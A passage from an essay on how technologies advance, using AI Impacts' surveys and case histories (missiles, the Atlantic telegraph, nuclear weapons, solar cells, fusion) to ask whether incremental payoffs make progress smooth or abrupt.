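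The lower limit comes from physics. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest range is:

range = launch speed² ÷ acceleration due to gravity

To cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, a ballistic missile needs a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. A missile with a horizontal speed of 2,314 knots would have been just 100 years ahead of the trend, but it would have fallen into the sea after less than 300 kilometres. An aeroplane can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel, but the first missile to make the crossing had to be many times faster than any aeroplane then flying the route.

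German V-2 rockets had been much faster than aeroplanes since the Second World War. AI Impacts (2015) lists one that reached a height of about 175 kilometres in 1944, which implies a launch speed of at least 3,600 knots and a range of about 350 kilometres. That range was enough to bombard London from the continent but was a small fraction of the width of the Atlantic.

The calculation for aeroplanes can be roughly repeated for rockets. If rockets went from 3,600 knots in 1944 to 10,000 in 1957, they gained about 490 knots a year. On that trend, they would have overtaken aeroplanes in about 1937. AI Impacts' figures imply that aeroplanes gained about 18 knots a year, so over the 20 years to 1957 the jump is 20 × (490 ÷ 18 − 1), or about 520 years. Rockets did not improve in a straight line, and launch speed is not quite the same as average speed, so only the rough size of the result is meaningful.

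AI Impacts points out that someone watching both trends could plausibly have predicted this jump. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, and once they were fast enough to reach another continent, the delivery speed of weapons had to leap. Physics also set a minimum size for the jump, which would still have been about 360 years at 7,000 knots. The only ways to avoid a jump were for aeroplanes to approach the speed of rockets first, or for rockets to improve slowly enough that aeroplanes kept up. The date was harder to predict than the size, because it depended on how much governments chose to spend on longer-range rockets.

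### The transatlantic telegraph

A telegraph cable that crosses only nine-tenths of an ocean carries no messages. By the 1850s telegraphs had been sending messages overland for years, but a message from New York to London still went by ship, which took over a week. In August 1858 a cable first connected the two sides of the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the time to send 140 characters and finds a discontinuity equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate.

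The threshold explains much of why this figure is so large. The metric is the speed of a message across one ocean, so it excludes technologies that work only on land. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years of progress in broader measures of telecommunications performance.

The first cable was also much less useful than the figure suggests. Queen Victoria's greeting of 98 words took about 16 hours to send. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) explains that the signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them several times. One engineer raised the voltage to solve the problem, but this destroyed the insulation, and the cable failed after a few weeks and only 400 messages. At the pace of the Queen's greeting, a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. At the pace of President Buchanan's reply, which took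 10 hours for 149 words, a ship would have been faster above about 3,400 words. The jump of two thousand years on the chosen metric therefore did not help anyone who wanted to send a long report.

Another eight years passed before a lasting cable connected the continents in July 1866. It was so much faster than the first cable that AI Impacts records a second discontinuity, of 1,335 years. The first discontinuity is almost invisible on a graph that includes both.

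Investors could see the threshold clearly during these eight years, because the first cable had carried messages and New York had celebrated with a parade. Yet investment did not surge, and AI Impacts attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. American Heritage's *Time Machine* recounts that the project languished until the promoter Cyrus Field had raised £50,000 in England and secured the *Great Eastern* to lay a new cable. An attempt in 1865 failed when the cable broke after more than a thousand miles and its end sank. Field then had to set up another company.

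Field seems to have led all five attempts and put in a lot of his own money. Without his persistence, the second cable might have come years later, but the jump would have been about the same size, because any working cable would have been far faster than a ship. Investors' doubts were reasonable after so many failures. Investors were being asked to pay for a cable across the entire ocean before earning anything, and a cable that broke near the end was worth nothing.

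### Nuclear weapons

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the explosion of one kilogram of it. Over about eleven centuries, the best figure rose from roughly 0.5, for gunpowder, to a little under 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500.

*The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) equates this leap to "something like 6000 years of progress in one step". Relative effectiveness had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, so each doubling took at least 550 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes just over 11 doublings, and 11 times 550 is about 6,000. AI Impacts' later case study, *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, estimates about 7,000 years, and more than 3,000 even under other assumptions about the past trend. Extending a straight line through the same two early figures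 gives over three million years, a result that reflects how slowly explosives had improved more than how powerful the bomb was.

Most of the jump seems to come from physics. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, notes that nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with nothing in between. But the first product to use a powerful energy source doesn't have to be powerful itself. The first jet-propelled cars were only slightly faster than the best piston-engine cars, and improved quickly afterwards. Similarly, the first nuclear bombs could have wasted nearly all their energy and been only slightly more powerful than TNT.

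Grace argues that the need for a critical mass ruled out weak early nuclear bombs. A chain reaction sustains itself only if enough of the particles from each splitting atom hit other atoms, which requires a certain amount of uranium or plutonium packed closely together. With less than that, there is no nuclear explosion. Even if people had put a little effort into nuclear weapons every year for centuries, they would have had no bombs for a long time and then suddenly powerful ones.

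A commenter on the post disagreed, saying that engineers can make very small nuclear explosions. The American Davy Crockett, for example, had the power of only 10 tons of TNT. Poor material can also make a bomb blow itself apart before it releases much energy. Another commenter replied that the Davy Crockett was still very powerful for its weight. It matters more whether a feeble bomb would have been much easier to build in 1945. If it would have needed nearly as much scarce uranium or plutonium as a powerful one, there was no reason to build it first.

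The critical mass in any case explains only a small part of the historical jump. As Grace (2015) argues in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first explosion. Suppose weak bombs had been possible and had improved steadily throughout those years. Explosives would still have made nearly a thousand years of progress every year. (People also use the critical mass as an analogy for AI that improves itself, but that concerns the reaction inside a single pile of uranium, not the history of weapons.)

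The American programme to build the bomb, the Manhattan Project, cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars. About 90% of the money went on factories and on producing the uranium and plutonium. The whole programme came to roughly 1% of a year's national income, spread over several years. To find out whether this bought better value as well as a bigger explosion, AI Impacts compared the cost of equal amounts of explosive energy:

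| Explosive | Approximate cost of the energy in one ton of TNT (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | 5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | 10,400 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | 16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, including development | 111,000 |
| American plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons | 400 |

By this measure the first atomic bombs were no better value than TNT, and ammonium nitrate was cheaper than either. The comparison is rough, because the figures for conventional explosives cover only the material, while those for atomic bombs cover the whole weapon. AI Impacts also lacks a long series of earlier prices, so it cannot calculate a discontinuity, and concludes only that there was no clear jump in cost-effectiveness and that the evidence is weak. The estimate for 2013 is even rougher, since some of those weapons may be refurbished old ones, but it suggests that nuclear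 explosives eventually became much cheaper than TNT, long after the jump in power.

Grace doubts that the example of the gun explains the bomb, even though the bomb fits what that example predicts: a huge rise in capability at a cost that cancelled the gain. A few years before the bomb was built, most physicists did not believe it was possible, so nobody was putting off building one until the price fell. Once the American government took the idea seriously, it was willing to spend a noticeable share of national income on it.

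Grace suggests instead that the bomb could have been cheaper than older weapons of the same power from the moment of its discovery, but the United States spent the difference on getting it sooner. Because the country was at war, it would pay for speed up to the point where the bomb cost about as much as those older weapons. The project pursued several methods of enriching uranium at once, which accounted for about half the total cost, and other countries later built their own bombs for much less. On this view, spending did surge, but only after an unforeseen discovery, and it mainly sped up the bomb's arrival, since physics had already fixed roughly how powerful it would be.

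The threshold may still have made the nuclear bomb budget larger. Grace compares this to a shop that sells toothpaste only by the bucket. A customer may decide the bucket is worth the price, but would have spent far less if the shop had also sold small tubes. If cheap, weak nuclear bombs had been possible, a moderate programme might have looked like the best choice.

Explosive energy per dollar is also an imperfect measure of what a government at war wants to buy. An atomic bomb needs only one aeroplane, while dropping the same amount of explosive in ordinary bombs takes many, and those aeroplanes and their crews seem to cost much more than the bombs they carry. Grace therefore thinks the full cost of an attack may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive. If so, the bomb was also a jump in value, and the spending on it did not offset the whole gain.

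## How technologies advance before their main market pays

A technology can attract money for improvements decades before it reaches its main market. Some technologies find a stepping-stone market, a small group of buyers who accept an early, weak or costly version because nothing else does the job. Others advance on research money from governments, universities or patient investors. Either source can keep capability rising while improvements still earn nothing extra in the main market.

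The threshold technology described earlier gained 1 unit of capability a year from seed money and took a century to reach 100, where it began to earn 100 a year. Suppose a small group of buyers will pay 5 a year once capability reaches 10, and a larger group brings the total to 20 a year once it reaches 30. If firms again put a fifth of their revenue into research, capability rises by 1 unit a year for ten years, by 2 a year for the next ten, and then by 5 a year. The technology reaches its main market after 34 years, compared with 55 if only the first group buys. Revenue still jumps from 20 to 100 at that point, but capability growth speeds up only twice along the way, and neither change is big enough to count as a jump.

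### Solar cells from orbit to the grid

Bell Telephone Laboratories produced the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. According to Invention & Technology's *Solar Power*, Chapin, who worked on the cell, calculated that at $286 a watt, a homeowner would have to pay $1.43 million for enough cells to power an average American house. His colleague Gordon Raisbeck was more hopeful and predicted in 1955 that the cells would find use "in inaccessible places where no lines go".

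Solar cells were first worth their high price in orbit. The US Navy had planned to run its Vanguard satellite on batteries alone, but Hans Ziegler, an army engineer, got the plan changed, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Photovoltaics in Satellites*. Vanguard I carried solar cells into space in 1958. Electricity in space cost so much that solar cells could compete even above $200 per kilowatt-hour, at least a thousand times the American wholesale price, according to *Solar Photovoltaics* (Nemet, 2012). In the 1960s and 1970s, the US space programme and the Department of Defense together made up more than half of the world market.

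As prices fell, solar cells found buyers on Earth. In the 1970s, operators of lighthouses, drilling rigs and remote railway crossings bought them because connecting to the grid would have cost more. Telephone relay stations, off-grid homes, calculators, watches and toys followed. These uses became important in the mid-1980s, when energy prices dropped and, as *How did Solar Power Get Cheap?* recounts, the United States sharply cut its funding for solar research. Nemet credits these uses with letting the industry keep expanding until the late 1990s. Governments then helped the industry reach its main market. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, with payments that shrank to zero over ten years, and Germany supported a much larger market in the 2000s.

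Our World in Data's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* gives solar module prices at three points in this history. The last column is derived from these prices.

| Year | Price per watt (2019 dollars) | Typical uses around that time | Average fall per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1,865 | A few toys, and satellites from 1958 | – |
| 1976 | 106 | Lighthouses, railway crossings, vaccine refrigerators | 13% |
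| 2019 | 0.38 | Homes and power stations on the grid | 12% |

The average pace hardly changed, even though the buyers changed almost completely. Comparing only three dates can hide a lot of unevenness. Prices rose from around 2005 to 2007, when subsidies brought in many new customers. Nemet attributes about half of the increase to more expensive materials and most of the rest to customers' willingness to pay more, so price is an imperfect measure of how good the technology was.

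In 2009 electricity from a new large solar plant cost $359 per megawatt-hour, more than three times as much as from a new coal plant. Ten years later it cost 89% less, while coal power cost about the same. In 2012 Nemet still considered solar too expensive for widespread use without substantial further improvement. Solar has since grown from 1 or 2% of the world's electricity to 7 or 8% in about six years, he told Inside Climate News in *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*. The price of coal power was a payoff threshold for solar. Solar did not need a sudden fall in price to cross it, and sales grew quickly afterward.

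### What each doubling of output does

Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, noticed in 1936 that the cost of a product tends to fall by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. In symbols, Wright's law is:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how quickly costs fall. Doubling the output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For solar modules the price has fallen by an average of 20.2% per doubling, so 2^(−b) is 0.798 and b is about 0.33. In 1976 the world had 0.3 megawatts of solar panels and a watt cost $106. At the average rate, the price would be 106 × 0.798, or about $85, at 0.6 megawatts and about $68 at 1.2 megawatts.

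The law explains why such small markets could matter so much. Doubling the world's solar capacity in 1976 took only another 300,000 watts of panels, which would have cost customers at most $32 million. Starting from 300,000 megawatts, the same percentage fall in price requires a million times as many panels. Early doublings are cheap, so a few buyers with an urgent need can bring the price down a long way. Later doublings need larger groups of buyers, who usually will not pay as much. Nemet describes this pattern in the history of solar, where buyers in each new market would pay less than those in the last.

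Wright's law also tends to produce smooth progress. If cumulative output grows by 25% every year, the cost of solar modules falls by about 7% every year. Even a tenfold rise in cumulative output within a single year would cut the price by only about 53%, a discontinuity of about five years at the historical pace. If sales stop, the price stops falling.

All this assumes that production lowers costs, but lower costs could instead lead people to buy more. Our World in Data points to a study of the Second World War by François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer that helps separate these two explanations. Governments ordered weapons because they were at war, not because weapons had become cheap. Costs fell quickly as wartime production accumulated, and more slowly once demand shrank. This is good evidence that production can drive costs down, though military orders for weapons are not much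 like household purchases of solar panels.

For solar cells, the formula also covers several causes. Nemet found that factories a hundred times larger, a doubling of the modules' efficiency and cheaper silicon explained almost all of the fall in cost over three decades. Practice on the production line contributed little. Firms built the larger factories because they expected sales, but most of the gains in efficiency came from elsewhere. Universities and government laboratories, which had no experience of large-scale production, made 10 of 16 advances in the record efficiency of laboratory cells since 1980. Most of the biggest technical improvements date from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, when the United States spent over a billion dollars on solar research. Sales for satellites and calculators kept the industry going, but they did not fund all the advances that reduced its costs.

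### When a technology moves to a larger market

Gradual technical progress can look abrupt when people put a technology to a new use. Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, argues this using the history of wireless communication from Heinrich Hertz's laboratory experiments to modern wireless telephones. Levinthal compares the process to speciation in biology, where part of a population settles in a new habitat and its descendants gradually adapt to the different conditions and become a separate species. Levinthal argues that the critical event in technology is a similar move to a new use, and that the equipment may barely change at first.

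How a technology develops after entering a new market depends on what people there want and how much money they have. Hertz needed to detect radio waves only across a room to test a theory of physics. Shipping companies needed signals that could reach moving ships far out at sea, where cables could not. Engineers needed a steady wave to transmit speech, instead of the bursts that a spark produces. Each use therefore required different improvements, and a richer market could pay for them faster. Levinthal adds that the new form of a technology may later spread to other markets and replace what people used there before.

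On this account, entering a larger market mainly changes the pace and direction of a technology's progress. By the measure that AI Impacts uses, a faster pace is not a discontinuity unless the change is extreme. If a metric's yearly gain rises fivefold when the technology enters the larger market, the first year's progress is only four years ahead of the old trend. The gain would have to rise elevenfold to put it ten years ahead. Sales, meanwhile, can easily grow a hundredfold, so the change may look revolutionary to someone who follows sales even if engineers consider the year ordinary.

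Components can make such a move too. In *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jeffrey Funk, who studies how new technologies become commercially viable, gives the example of the iPhone. Apple's app store made sense only once flash memory was cheap enough for a phone to hold many apps, and processors were fast and cheap enough to download them quickly. Makers of computers, cameras and music players had been buying better chips for years, which helped pay to develop the parts the iPhone later used.

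A stepping-stone market does not always prevent a jump in the main market, however, because it can fund a hidden trend as readily as a visible one. Overland telegraphs had paying customers before the first Atlantic cable, and military demand had helped to develop the bomber that Alcock and Brown flew, yet the speed of Atlantic messages and travel still jumped.

Solar differed because power companies compare sources of electricity largely by price. It could enter their market in earnest only at about the time its price matched coal's, so it had no time to build a hidden lead. Aeroplanes, by contrast, were faster than any ship before they had enough range to compete. A stepping-stone market is therefore most likely to lead to a smooth entry when the main market's buyers are waiting for the same quality they later judge the technology by.

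Levinthal's argument rests on the history of one industry, and a historian can usually find some change of use before any commercial success. The argument is more useful as a warning about how to read such histories than as a rule for predicting how a technology will develop.

### Improvement without any production

Some technologies improve for years before anyone makes them for sale. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) studied 13 technologies that improved rapidly during this period. They included organic (carbon-based) transistors, solar cells and displays; solar cells and displays made from quantum dots, which are crystals so small that their size affects the colour of light they absorb or emit; quantum computers; resistive memory, which stores data as changes in electrical resistance; and Josephson junctions, which are superconducting switches.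 Wright's law, which ties improvement to doublings of cumulative production, cannot account for this progress because there was no commercial output to double.

Funk and Magee identify three ways in which researchers did it:

- They created new materials that make better use of the physical effect behind a device. Funk credits new materials with most of the progress in organic devices, quantum-dot devices and quantum computers. A better scientific understanding of the effect told researchers which materials were worth trying.
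- They changed the process by which they made a material or device. Depositing a thin film at a different temperature, for example, can leave fewer defects in it.
- They made features smaller. This accounts for most of the improvement in resistive memory and Josephson junctions, just as shrinking transistors improved ordinary computer chips.

A laboratory can try any of these on a handful of samples. Each offers many small steps, because there is usually another compound to test or another fraction of a micrometre to remove. A grant-maker who is satisfied with a better measurement can pay for the attempts.

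Research also borrows from industries that have customers, so a field with no sales of its own may depend on other industries' sales. Solar manufacturers, for example, used surplus silicon from chip makers, saws from radial tyre production and printing techniques from lithography.

The study selected technologies that had improved quickly, so it does not show how often technologies improve quickly before they are sold. Better laboratory performance also does not mean that a large market is near. Funk looked up the sales of technologies that *Technology Review* named between 2001 and 2005 as coming breakthroughs, most of them based on recent science. Of the 33 for which Funk found figures, 22 had markets of less than $1 billion, including 14 of less than $100 million, and only four had passed $10 billion. A technology's record performance can rise smoothly for years and then stop mattering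 because a cheaper alternative wins or funders lose interest.

### Fusion

Fusion power is a longer test of research without revenue. A fusion reactor would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Reactors would earn their main income from electricity, and none has yet sold any on a commercial scale. Physicists have nevertheless been able to measure their progress for decades. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compiled results from a wide range of experiments according to the density of the fuel, its temperature and how long it keeps its energy. Multiplying the three gives a convenient score:

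triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

Another measure is the energy gain, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that goes into heating or compressing the fuel. A gain of 1 is called scientific breakeven. A power station needs a much higher gain because its equipment also wastes energy.

The tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot fuel in a magnetic field, came close to breaking even in the 1990s. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, show that tokamaks set their record for the triple product in 1996 and for gain in 1997. The Joint European Torus in Britain, which set the gain record, later set records for fusion energy from a single experiment, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, but at gains of only 0.33 and 0.37. Its researchers were practising long runs and preparing for ITER, a larger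 international tokamak, rather than trying for a higher gain.

The next advance in gain came from a different kind of machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers to crush a small capsule of fuel. In December 2022 it became the first machine to pass breakeven, with a gain of 1.5. Its gain had reached about 2.4 by May 2024 and 4.13 in April 2025. These figures count only the energy in the laser light as input, not the much larger amount of electricity the lasers consume.

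The laser results also show how a metric can stop tracking progress as a technology improves. Once fusion in the centre of the capsule heats the fuel around it, the reaction spreads and blows the capsule apart sooner. This shortens the confinement time and lowers the triple product, even as the energy gain rises. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end the facility's triple-product record with an experiment of August 2021. Someone who looked only at the triple product would conclude that progress had stopped just before the most important experiments.

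Public research money has kept fusion advancing, but not steadily. The best energy gain did not improve for over twenty years, then increased several times over within a few years. This may be partly because fusion experiments are so large. A tokamak team that has reached the limit of its machine may have to wait many years for the next one.

By August 2026, the National Ignition Facility was still the only fusion machine to have passed breakeven. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems intends its tokamak SPARC to be the next, as Shankland (2026) explains in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*. Private investors now fund fusion alongside governments. Fusion companies raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 (Tracey, 2026, *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn*). That was 69% more than in the previous year, and the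 first fusion company has gone public (Marshall, 2026, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*). Helion Energy plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, but TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) is sceptical.

These investors are funding fusion before it reaches the threshold where it can pay off, just as investors funded driverless cars for years. If their money leads to much faster progress than public budgets did, fusion may still show the surge expected of a threshold technology.

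### Small units and large ones

A solar panel produces about 320 watts, and a large nuclear reactor about a billion. A billion watts of capacity therefore takes over 3 million panels but only one reactor. Going from the first panel to that many doubles the number built more than 21 times, and each doubling gives the manufacturer a chance to find a cheaper method, whereas the builder of one reactor has not yet doubled production even once.

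Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, tested whether energy technologies with smaller units improve faster. They compared each technology's typical unit size with the percentage by which its cost fell per doubling of cumulative capacity. Costs fell more per doubling for technologies with smaller units, and unit size accounted for about 33% of the variation. Because larger units can be cheaper per watt due to size alone, Wilson and colleagues also removed this effect and counted doublings in the number of units instead. Size again accounted for about 33% of the variation, though in a smaller set of technologies.

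Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, found a similar but weaker pattern in 41 technologies:

| Size of one unit | Fall in cost per doubling of capacity, on the fitted trend |
|---|---|
| Under 10 kilowatts | More than 17% |
| 10 kilowatts to 100 megawatts | 11% to 17% |
| Over 100 megawatts | Less than 11% |

Growth from one megawatt to a million takes about 20 doublings. Over that span, a technology whose cost falls by 11% with each doubling ends up costing four times as much as one that started at the same cost and fell by 17%. At the extremes, the cost of central air conditioners fell by 39% per doubling, while that of pumped hydroelectric storage rose by 2%. Nuclear power is an outlier in Wilson and colleagues' data because its cost rose as the world built more of it.

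One advantage of small units is that a manufacturer can try new designs cheaply. Sweerts and colleagues note that a firm making thousands of small devices can introduce a new design quickly and scrap a poor one early. A company that spends ten years building a power station is stuck with any mistakes in its design. Small units are also easier to sell early. A single solar panel can power the light on a buoy, and its buyer needs neither a billion dollars nor confidence in the future of solar power, whereas a thousandth of a nuclear power station is useless. If a technology comes only in large units, its first customer must risk a lot of money, and an early version may not be good enough for anyone.

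The statistics only partly support this explanation. In the data of Sweerts and colleagues, unit size accounts for only 22% of the variation in rates of improvement, and researchers had estimated those rates in different ways. Eight of the ten fastest-improving technologies consume energy, as household appliances do, so the apparent effect of size may partly be a difference between appliances and power stations. Technologies with large units can also become cheaper as the units get bigger. Wilson and colleagues cite a finding that bigger plants explain almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. Some jobs, such as long-haul flights, have no small-unit alternative.

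Neither study measures whether progress was smooth, and a technology that improves quickly could still improve in bursts. But like having more researchers, making many cheap and partly independent attempts should even out the luck of any single attempt in a way that a few expensive attempts cannot.

### Does smooth progress need a commercial payoff?

A technology can advance smoothly even if each small gain doesn't earn money in its main market. For half a century solar cells were too expensive to compete on the grid, but their price still fell at a fairly regular average rate. Organic transistors and quantum computers improved without any commercial production. Smooth progress seems to need somebody who will pay for the next small gain, but that person need not be the eventual customer. A university laboratory that raises the efficiency of a cell from 20% to 21% may get a publication and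 another grant, which is an incremental payoff for the laboratory even if the cell never goes on sale.

Still, the source of the money affects how reliable progress is. One government can suddenly halve a research budget, as the history of American solar research suggests, while thousands of calculator buyers are unlikely to all stop buying at once. A funder may also create its own threshold by paying only for a spectacular result. Solar did best with both stepping-stone markets and research budgets, since each was strong at times when the other was weak.

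Progress is therefore more likely to be smooth when incremental improvements pay off in the main market, but the lack of such a payoff is a poor reason by itself to predict a jump. There is more reason to predict one when the technology also lacks a smaller market, a steady research budget and a cheap way to test ideas. Nuclear weapons had none of these before 1939, and fusion has had only the research budget for most of its history.

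The evidence is also biased toward technologies that succeeded. Solar power is famous because it reached the grid, and historians have less reason to write about a technology that lost its small market halfway. Nemet calls the solar industry fortunate because not every technology has natural markets to sustain it along the way.

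## What surveys of many technologies show

Case histories can explain why one technology advanced smoothly and another suddenly, but researchers need to compare many technologies to learn how common sudden advances are and whether technologies that pay off incrementally have fewer of them. The largest comparison is a survey by AI Impacts, which is also the source of many of the cases discussed earlier. AI Impacts worked on it for several years and reported results for 38 trends in 2020.

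### How often large jumps occurred

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched the web for graphs with sudden rises. They looked for metrics related to each suggestion and kept the ones they could find data for. AI Impacts acknowledges that this method probably skewed the collection heavily towards large discontinuities.

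Ten events put at least one metric more than 100 years ahead of a clear trend, and another five produced clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the trends were so noisy or sparse that this was not very surprising. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained at least one jump that was both large and robust. AI Impacts treats such figures as a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies because it deliberately searched for jumps.

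The percentage also depends on how many metrics each subject is divided into. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, set records on three measures of structure height, and each counts as a separate trend. Grouping the metrics by case study gives 21 subjects, nine of which (43%) contained a large, robust jump.

On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, and for 38% in the trends that had at least one. They occurred about once per thousand years of a trend's history. The modern rate is probably higher, since most of the jumps came after 1800, when progress was faster and records were better. AI Impacts had earlier considered even ten-year jumps rare on metrics that people naturally care about. After the survey, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than expected, "though still not that common".

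Progress often sped up after a discontinuity. The pace of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the airspeed record was about 19 years ahead of its trend in 1956, and its average growth then rose from 16 to 129 miles an hour per year. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

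### Which trends jumped

If earnings from small gains make progress smoother, the qualities buyers pay for should jump less often than those they hardly care about. AI Impacts drew two relevant distinctions among its trends. It separated product trends, which concern objects made for use, from technical trends, which concern scientific results, and secondary features from measures of performance.

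| Type of trend | Number of trends | Jumps of 10 years or more, per trend | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as the highest temperature of a superconductor | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other types, such as books produced per century | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

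Including jumps that were not robust, the 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The difference fits the payoff explanation, because a builder can make a ship much larger by giving up something else, whereas overall performance improves only if the whole ship gets better.

Much of the gap comes from trends in the size of objects. Two trends in ship size and four in building height account for at least 37 of the 73 discontinuities in product features, assuming that AI Impacts counted height as a feature. The other ten trends average somewhere between 2 and 3.6 discontinuities each, still well above 0.7. Grace suggests that the gap may also exist because features are easier to measure, so researchers are more likely to find jumps in them.

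A "feature" can also be worth a lot to buyers. The published totals are consistent only if AI Impacts counted the speed of crossing the Atlantic as a feature, although shipping lines had competed on speed for decades. The categories are therefore only a rough guide to what people would pay for.

The survey also found about four times as many discontinuities in product trends as in technical trends. This seems to contradict the payoff explanation, because companies sell products but not technical achievements such as temperature records. But nearly all the product jumps were in features. Measures of product performance jumped less often than technical features did, and none of the six had a large jump, compared with three of the eight technical features. This is weak evidence because the groups are so small. If the three large-jump trends were randomly distributed among these fourteen, all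 three would be in the technical group about 15% of the time.

The history of cotton ginning shows how thin some of the data are. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's 1793 gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton ginned per person per day. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be over a thousand years ahead of the trend, but there may have been unrecorded machines in between.

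Value metrics would be the best test, but the survey included only three. None showed a discontinuity, though AI Impacts may have missed some because the metrics were so hard to measure.

### The ten largest jumps

The grouping by payoff below is an interpretation of AI Impacts' case histories of its ten large events. AI Impacts did not sort the events this way, and some could fit in more than one row.

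| Relation to payoff | Events | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| The technology passed a threshold for a new use | First and second Atlantic telegraph cables | 2,085 and 1,335 |
| | First nonstop flight across the Atlantic | 351 |
| | First intercontinental missile | About 500 |
| Somebody pushed a feature far beyond what most buyers wanted | The steamship *Great Eastern* | About 400 |
| | The Paris Gun | 227 |
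| A scientific discovery made much higher performance possible | High-temperature superconductors | 140 |
| | Nuclear weapons | About 7,000 |
| Unclear | The Pyramid of Djoser | Over 8,000 |
| | The George Washington Bridge | About 130 |

The four threshold events all depended on crossing the same ocean, so they are closer to one observation repeated than to four independent ones.

The *Great Eastern*, built in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace can tell, its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, built it because he thought it was a good idea. He designed it for voyages to the Far East, but there was never enough traffic on that route. It sailed the Atlantic instead, never filled its holds, and lost money for years. When a rock tore its hull, no dry dock in the United States was big enough to repair it.

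According to Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, nobody built a ship longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899. Sempere suggests that the ship is an example of one person causing a sizeable jump by disregarding economic incentives. Its poor earnings probably discouraged anyone from copying it. The ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, but weight grows roughly with the cube of length, so the jump looks much larger in tons than in metres.

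In 1918 the German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. The shells rose about 25 miles, far higher than anything people had launched before, but this altitude was only a side effect of the gun's range. The shells carried little explosive, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Its main purpose seems to have been to damage Parisians' morale. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody thought it worth building. If so, the jump in altitude came from a change in what an army wanted, and the underlying technology may have improved gradually.

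Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance when they are cold enough. The first one found, in 1911, was mercury, which worked below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). From then until the mid-1980s, the record temperature rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. Physicists thought the leading theory, published in 1957, ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and a related material passed 90 kelvin the next year. The record then rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year.

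The payoff curve explains little about this jump. A new class of materials turned out to be much better than the old one, and the accepted theory gave little reason to expect it. Nuclear weapons belong in the same group because they followed the discovery of fission, although the need for a critical mass was also a threshold.

Korzekwa (2020) calculates that the longest suspension bridge span grew by an average of 3.8 metres a year between 1826 and 1929. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. The crossing was unusually valuable because it joined New York City to New Jersey, and the bridge became the busiest motor bridge in the world. Its engineer also relied on a new theory that long decks need less stiffening, which allowed a deck far thinner for its length than was usual. The value of the crossing, the new theory, or both could explain the leap.

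The Pyramid of Djoser, built in about 2650 BC, was 62.5 metres tall, and the previous record was 13 metres. Four still taller pyramids followed within about a century, but nobody built anything taller than the last of them for nearly 4,000 years. The pyramids were not commercial products, and it is difficult to say how much a king valued an extra metre of height.

None of these groups proves that an incremental payoff prevents jumps. Shipping lines earned money from faster crossings for decades, yet the aeroplane was much faster than their ships.

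Some trends did not jump. Three measures of particle accelerator performance rose without a discontinuity of even ten years' progress, although physicists build accelerators for research. Organic transistors also improved smoothly, so technical progress can evidently be smooth even with few ordinary customers. The total capacity of transatlantic communication cables grew smoothly too, although the first two cables had caused enormous jumps in message speed.

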